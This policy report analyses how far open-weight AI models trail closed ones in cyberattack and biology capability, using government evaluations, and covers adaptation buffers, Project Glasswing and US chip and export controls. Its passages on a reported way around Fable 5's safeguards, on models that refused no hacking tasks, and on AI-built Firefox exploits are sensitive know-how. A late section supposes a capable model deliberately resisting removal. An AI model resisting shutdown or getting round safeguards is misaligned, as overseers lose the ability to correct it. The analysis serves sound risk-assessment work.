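The agencies also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The most serious attack lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

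Raschka puts the same Kimi K3 only 95 days behind on general ability. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the contrast, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers, so a student model can't learn from them.

Kimi's next version did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December 8, describes three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that the first is a small company network called Doing Life, where every machine runs antivirus software and weaker login methods are disabled. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither could complete the third range, Zero Energy. Each successful attack by Kimi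 cost about $42, and AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. The results do support the looser conclusion that an open-weight model can now carry out attacks that only closed models could manage in June.

Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". The lag could be seven months if it is measured from Mythos Preview in April. AISI did not compare Kimi with Mythos Preview on the new ranges, but Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests.

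### The American assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers more subjects than AISI's studies. To combine many tests into one score, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

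A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. This lets models be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time.

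By this method, GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months older. GLM-5.2 was therefore further behind in overall ability than in hacking, while Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and closed models varied by test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly more than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within about two points of GLM-5.2 on all the software, science and mathematics tests, but on a set of hacking puzzles it scored an estimated 32%, compared with 39.3% for GLM-5.2.

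Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind closed models. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which implies a lag of more than four months. PortBench is private, so developers can't have trained their models on its questions.

### Measurements of general ability

Epoch AI's general index combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at three months, or about seven points on that index. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or eight points, for the period since January.

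Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that they trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses a different kind of data, from the research organisation METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it. Mozilla finds that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

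The lag is longer for people who want to run a model at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year, according to its page *Open-weight models*. The same page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

Projections of the trend have been inaccurate. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index from the same firm.

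### Why the figures differ

Two further estimates cover hacking. The Decoder reports that in April 2026 the research group Lyptus, using 291 tasks, put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's hacking index.

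| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months at publication, 3 by December 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best at each date, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Trend across several models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General score | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking score | 4 months |
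| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Open models generally | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New ranges | About 5 months |

GLM-5.2 appears four times in the table, with lags from four months to nearly seven, because each lag is measured on a different test. The lag is longer on long network attacks than on short puzzles, and longer on a private programming test than on questions that have circulated for years. Tests on which most good models score above 90% can hardly show a lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every test belongs to a particular era of AI, so a single set of tests is a poor way to compare models across years.

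Some of the disagreement comes only from measuring the lag at different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October result as a comparison with closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If that means six to seven months before October, GLM-5.3's lag when it came out in August would have been about two months shorter, at four or five months, in line with AISI's estimates.

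Results also depend on how much computation a test allows. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle 3.1-hour hacking tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. AISI gives every model the same number of tokens. If it gave every model the same amount of money instead, the cheaper open-weight models could use many more tokens, and some might score closer to the frontier.

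Statistical error can also shift the measured lag by months. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier. A score at the bottom of the interval would put Kimi level with models from before GPT-5, more than eight months behind, while a score at the top would make it about as good as the best closed models then on sale. The real uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller, since some errors affect all the scores alike, but a change from three months to four is still weak evidence of a trend.

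For planning purposes, four to seven months is a reasonable range for how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, because several groups reached similar figures with different tests. The shorter lags on general indexes are a less reliable guide to any particular danger, as Kimi K3 shows.

### Safeguards, defended networks and biology

These comparisons measure what closed models can do without their outer safeguards. CAISI turned off the filters on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 before testing their hacking ability, but customers get those models with the filters on. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's test of its safeguards. Someone with bad intentions may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is several months behind than from the best closed model on sale. When a capable open-weight model comes out may matter more to that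 person than anything the leading companies release.

The ranges are also easier targets than many real networks. "The Last Ones" has no defenders who respond to an attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attacker to find. The newer ranges have better security but still no human defenders. AISI warns that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

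Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, that need only a single click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier at the time, so a lag of that size offers little protection to users who have not yet received the fix.

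No comparable measurement exists for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that it answers sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct. AISI says its hacking results support no conclusions about other subjects. Governments therefore have much less evidence for planning against biological misuse than against cyberattacks, even though a fixed level of ability matters most in biology.

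### The next jump in ability

In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict how quickly open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a model of that generation about as quickly as the old lag would suggest, but this is only one case, from a single company.

Closed models have already advanced further. According to Martin, the week before AISI published its results for Kimi, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's most capable closed models in 2027. That forecast is consistent with a lag of four to seven months, but also with one twice as long.

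The true gap is longer than any of these figures because AI companies have models they haven't released, but nobody can measure the lag behind such a model until someone releases one that matches it. When a company later releases a model that is much more capable, outsiders also can't tell how much of the improvement is new and how much the company already had months before.

### How many organisations can train such a model

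The lag depends only on the best open-weight model, so a short lag doesn't mean that many developers are close behind. Lambert's October 2026 timeline of the most important open-weight models has four entries for that year, three from Z.ai and one from Moonshot. The entries for 2023 to 2025 come from eight companies, including Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI. The timeline is one researcher's selection and leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it suggests that fewer companies now lead open-weight development, even as millions of people have gained the ability to download their models.

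The cost of the final training run probably isn't the main reason open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Many companies could pay for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, but few have produced a model as good.

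The measured lag is therefore sensitive to the decisions of a few companies. If American developers had been the only ones to publish their weights, the lag on December 3 would have been 177 days instead of 93.

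## Using the time before a dangerous capability is widely available

A lag of a few months is useful only if people prepare during it. Toner calls the time available an adaptation buffer: a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still strengthen their defences. It starts when someone can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available:

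buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

The lag starts when a closed model comes out, but a good forecast can start the buffer before any model has the capability. If nobody notices the capability at first, defenders have less time than the full lag.

Toner writes that developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or by delaying their spread. Forecasting can include trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Toner rejects permanent nonproliferation as an answer to misuse but supports limited restrictions that allow more time to prepare.

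The buffer before one biological capability becomes widely available began some time ago. In its safety report on Deep Research, a tool it launched in early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner treated this as a clear forecast and argued that work on defences should start at once.

Hacking ability has been harder to forecast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A defender who had planned around the November estimate would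 have had much less time than expected.

### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines how a society can reduce the harm from a capability that people already have. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy deals with the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and deals with the other three.

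They call measures against dangerous use avoidance, measures that stop the use from causing harm defence, and measures that limit the wider effects remedy. One of their examples is an attack on critical infrastructure, applied here to a power grid:

| Stage | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A small terrorist group uses a model to attack the grid | Avoidance: international agreements to trace and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
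| Initial harm | Part of the grid goes offline | Defence: AI tools that find and fix flaws first; networks for sharing information about attacks |
| Impact | Hospitals and other services lose power, and people may die | Remedy: backup power, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid, compensation |

State hackers have already cut power to Ukrainian cities without using AI. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could let small groups carry out such attacks, and these groups may fear retaliation less than states do.

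The effect of the three kinds of measure can be written as a product:

expected damage = attempts × share that succeed × damage per success

Avoidance reduces the first term, defence the second and remedy the third. Halving all three cuts the expected damage to an eighth. But if the spread of the capability also multiplies the number of attempts by ten, the expected damage ends up a quarter higher than at the start. Attackers can also move to weaker targets, so the real benefit may be smaller than calculated. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation to complement restrictions on models.

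"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring the results. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Knowing the right response doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Societies took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they have much less time to adapt to AI.

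### Warnings and early access to strong models

Several public bodies already warn defenders about new threats. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers already exploit. In Britain, AISI tests models and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. These bodies need to know what a model can do before it spreads, and the developer usually knows first.

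The main US arrangement for sharing that knowledge is a voluntary scheme set up by Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

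A warning may also reach the public before there is a remedy. Martin reports that US agencies warned in 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. On December 8, after reports that the NSA had pressed companies to curb such research, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. The block may delay attackers, but it also deprives outside researchers of a tool for finding out which systems need replacing.

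Defenders can do more with a warning if they also have a strong model to search their own systems for flaws. For now, developers largely decide who gets one. Under the executive order, the government can help a willing developer choose trusted partners. The order also directs CISA to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to obtain for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But the order gives none of them a right to access, and CISA's work depends on available funds. A small water company would also need staff who could act on what the model found.

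### Repairing software in critical services

The US government has the clearest power to order repairs within its own agencies. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first and lets them postpone the rest. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out four questions for deciding how urgent a flaw is:

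- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can they automate the whole attack?
- Does the attack give them total or only partial control?

If all the answers indicate high risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Agencies had 180 days, until December 7, to start meeting the new deadlines.

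CISA can issue binding directives only to federal civilian agencies. The directive does not apply to contractors, as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains, though agencies must review their contracts with companies that run their systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, required matching rules by the same December date. AFCEA reports that CISA only "strongly encouraged" state and local governments and infrastructure operators to follow the directive, so a town's water company, for example, is not required to follow it.

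Much critical software also includes open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain a lot of this code and have no general legal duty to fix it by a given date. The June executive order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and prioritise repairs. Companies take part voluntarily. The order also asks officials to look for grant money to develop AI that detects flaws, although the greater shortage is now of people to fix them.

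### Screening DNA orders and detecting disease

Someone who gets instructions from a model for making a virus still needs the physical materials. A company that sells synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping. Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of measure avoidance, and it works whichever model the customer used.

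US policy on screening has rested on executive orders. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a framework under which scientists with federal money for the life sciences were to buy only from companies that screened their orders. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, and in May 2025 told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Neither president's order required sellers to screen customers without federal funding. An attacker is unlikely to depend on a federal grant and can look for a seller that doesn't screen, so closing this gap would take a law that binds the sellers themselves. Anyone whose plan for 2027 relies on screening should first check whether the replacement framework is in force and whom it covers.

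If screening fails, the next safeguard is to notice the outbreak early. In the United States, state laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to health departments. States hold most of the power to require these reports, and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects what they pass on. This system depends heavily on a doctor suspecting the disease and ordering the right test. An unfamiliar pathogen could spread for weeks before that happens. Toner recommends larger monitoring systems to shorten that delay, along with stockpiles of protective equipment and treatments that work against many pathogens.

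### Responding to incidents

The owner of a system is usually responsible for restoring it after an attack, though CISA can give advice and technical help. The FBI can investigate, and the June executive order prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A 2022 law directs CISA to write rules requiring infrastructure operators to report serious incidents.

Toner wants governments to plan for recovery across the whole economy after major AI-driven attacks. Bernardi and colleagues suggest rehearsing how to restart a grid. Ordinary attacks already show why recovery planning matters. A suspected ransomware attack in December 2026 forced a Paris clinic to cancel nearly 150 operations, according to The Record. Whatever tools attackers use, the harm to patients depends partly on how well a clinic can work without its computers.

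Information from one attack can protect the next target if companies share it. The US law that supports such sharing needs renewal, and The Record reported on December 8 that a House spending bill would extend it only briefly. Companies can't be sure which rules will apply over the next few years.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview and what they found

The best-documented attempt to use an adaptation buffer began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview generally and would first let selected defenders use it. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security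 groups.

The first group had few members from power, water or health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join once they met its security requirements, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to such tools.

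Mythos Preview found flaws that people and automated tests had missed for years. One 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both.

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to the company's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Outside firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical in open-source projects. About 91% were real, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. The model was good at finding real flaws but often overrated their severity, so people still had to decide which to fix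 first.

Repair was much slower. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, but as a result outsiders can't check most of the 10,000.

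Defenders with early access did not have this level of ability to themselves for long. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. The buffer had not ended, because OpenAI still controlled access to GPT-5.5 and could block dangerous requests. It would end when people could use similar abilities without a company's permission.

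### What the US government ordered in June

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including the company's own foreign employees. The government did not publish the order at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter.

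Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order did not name Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said access to its other models would continue.

According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had uncovered only minor flaws that were already known. Defenders make the same request every day, so a filter that blocks it would obstruct repair work, but allowing it may help an attacker who wants the list of flaws.

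*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that the letter required a licence for any export of the models and treated remote use as an export. The law firm describes both steps as new and doubts that existing law supports them. In three earlier advisory opinions, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

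On June 26, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of US infrastructure organisations. On June 30, Commerce withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The episode shows that a government can delay access to a closed model within hours. But American defenders went without Mythos 5 for two weeks because nobody had prepared a way to exclude some users and keep others.

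### What remained exposed in November

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had updated its public count of open-source flaws two days earlier, so it gives a good picture of how many were still unfixed when the weights came out. The May figures below come from a mailing-list post by Openwall (2026), which quoted the count at the time, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

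| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the backlog also tripled. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in that time, or about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

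The real backlog is probably smaller than this. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, and maintainers may reasonably decide not to fix others. Some fixes also go unrecorded. But outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 possible flaws, Anthropic was still holding back confirmed ones because it lacked the capacity to report them, and a fix protects only the users who install it.

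None of this shows that Kimi could find the same flaws, because breaking into AISI's simulated networks is a different task. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot had tried to reduce the danger by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. But the model still matched Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. Anyone could now look for unrepaired flaws with a model of that strength, while federal agencies still had about a month to comply with CISA's new deadlines.

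### Whether defenders can repair fast enough

These figures support the most practical objection to Toner's strategy, that repairs may take longer than the buffer lasts. Toner accepts that this could happen and that the damage could then be huge. Repairs to open-source software did take longer than the buffer lasted in 2026, at least for the flaws on Anthropic's list.

Repair went faster where the owner of the code had its own staff and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that companies had used Claude Security, a tool based on a weaker public model, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that much of the open-source delay comes from a shortage of people, which money could reduce. Defenders can also limit the damage before each flaw is fixed, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

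A published fix can lead attackers to the flaw it repairs, as in Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox. A programme that produces thousands of fixes can therefore leave users who are slow to install them worse off for a while, which is a good reason to use part of the buffer to work on automatic updates.

The buffer can also end without a new model, so a government that watches only for new releases could miss it. Toner points out that someone might discover a technique that makes existing models much better at hacking. Because models hack better with more tokens, cheaper computing alone could also make an old model more dangerous.

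Some people doubt that the threat justified such an effort. They argue, according to Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview on many tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about open-weight models, because OpenAI could monitor how people used GPT-5.5 and refuse them service.

### Biology and loss of control

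Defence may be harder in biology than in computing. A software company can copy a finished fix to millions of machines within days, while even a perfectly designed vaccine has to go through slow testing and manufacture, and people have to be willing to take it. Toner discusses using a newer model to design vaccines against viruses made with an older one, and expects this to work only partly and in some cases.

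Governments can prepare some biological defences before they know which pathogen will appear. Masks, broad-spectrum antivirals and spare vaccine factories remain useful when a better model comes out, and DNA screening can stop an attempt before anyone falls ill. But these measures take years to put in place at scale, and nobody has counted biological weaknesses the way Anthropic has counted software flaws. The argument for delaying the release of model weights is therefore stronger for models that could help make a pathogen than for models that are good at hacking.

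Relying on adaptation buffers also means assuming that the danger comes from people who misuse a model. Toner excludes the possibility that AI systems escape human control, because societies have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than their makers. If AI advances so fast that several such threats arrive within a few years, Toner is pessimistic about our chances.

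Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems to work better. Their suggestions include keeping a person involved in high-stakes decisions, auditing the systems' decisions and removing harmful systems from important roles. These measures work only if people can still understand the decisions and institutions can still reverse them. They would do much less against a highly capable model that deliberately resisted removal. In that case, early access might not help defenders at all, because the danger could begin inside the company that built the model.

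## Controls on chips, cloud computing and the publication of weights

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, maintainers had still not fixed thousands of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A few more months would have let them fix more of these flaws before the release. Governments can try to delay the spread of such models by limiting who can buy or rent advanced chips and which weights developers may publish. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whom it affects and how long it lasts.

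### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as governments keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from them. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which sells training data, at the time. The three don't expect to keep advanced AI from China. For rivals of that size they rely on deterrence, where a state avoids a reckless bid for dominance because it knows others could sabotage its data centres.

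"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a nonproliferation plan with three parts. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping people from smuggling them. Information security means protecting weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. AI security means putting safeguards into models and services so that customers can't use them to make weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies' information security to withstand well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model out of conviction, but not necessarily the best spies of a major power. Withstanding those spies could take years, they write, and would drive away foreign talent, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals. They think that publishing the weights of a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than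 theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon.

For AI security, Hendrycks and colleagues propose combining several imperfect safeguards. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal activity relates to weapons. Identity checks would let a working virologist use capabilities that a new anonymous account could not use. The government would test these safeguards, but they prefer liability to licensing because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause major harm.

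Each part slows a different kind of spread:

| Part of the plan | What it slows | How long the delay can last |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Training by actors who lack chips, and running models on a large scale | Months to a few years, depending on how scarce computing becomes for them |
| Information security | Theft and leaks of closed models | Until someone publishes an equally capable model |
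| AI security | Dangerous use through a developer's service | Until someone publishes an equally capable model |

Securing a closed model does little to prevent misuse once anyone can download an equally capable one. In hacking, downloadable models have recently caught up four to seven months after the closed model's release. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. Without a rule of this kind, better security at the laboratories would delay misuse by only those few months.

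### Licences for chips

An export licence is permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer or country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for advanced chips. Under the scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, a seller would name the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers in its application. Companies with a good record could skip the application if they reported every resale and every move.

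A licence shows only where a chip is supposed to be. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a company in Singapore that buys chips legally and then reroutes them to China. Inspectors could detect this by visiting the data centre or checking tamper-evident cameras inside it. Chips could also check their own location by timing signals from several known landmarks. This would locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong place could then switch itself off. Chips could also require regular authorisation to keep working, or be blocked from connecting to chips outside an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

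They focus on chips because a chip is a physical object that only a few companies can make, and because training compute closely predicts performance. They cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its scores on standard tests. But the compute needed to reach a given score falls every year, which is why Toner objects to treating compute like uranium.

The delay from a chip control can still be worth having. If the control leaves an actor with only 1/k of the computing it would otherwise have, and both chips and methods keep improving, the delay in reaching a fixed level of ability is:

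delay in years = ln(k) / ln(h × a)

Here h is the yearly improvement in computing per dollar and a is the yearly gain from better methods. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's compute and was therefore two years behind. His estimate falls between the formula's results for a twentyfold shortage, which are 2.6 years if methods improve 2.1-fold a year and about 11 months if they improve 20-fold.

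The measured lags of Chinese models are much shorter than two years. They don't count any time American companies had a model before releasing it, and chip controls don't stop followers from learning from published methods and stronger models' outputs. However, the formula assumes that the restricted actor's chips improve as fast as everyone else's, and the delay grows if they improve more slowly. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that Huawei can't make enough of them.

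### The rule on remote access

Until recently, a company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. A Chinese developer could train a model on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without importing them. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from using such arrangements to get round the limits on shipments. It is an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments.

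The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced*, 2026). A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary elsewhere.

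BIS also restored licence requirements for shipments to several groups of countries. It extended the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared that buyers would pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters can still send chips to their own data centres in those five countries if the exporter reports the transaction.

To comply with the rule, cloud providers have to check who ultimately owns each customer and how much compute the customer receives, so a name and a payment card aren't enough. The rule also applies to compute rented on behalf of a company it covers, so providers have to ask whether a customer is renting for someone else. A smuggler could divide one large order among several front companies. To detect this, providers would need to compare customers' owners, payments and patterns of use, and perhaps share their findings with each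 other.

A check aimed at dangerous training would need a wider scope than the November rule. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned about criminal groups, but such a group registered in an unlisted country could rent the same chips without triggering the November rule's remote-access provision.

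### Why training is easier to control than use

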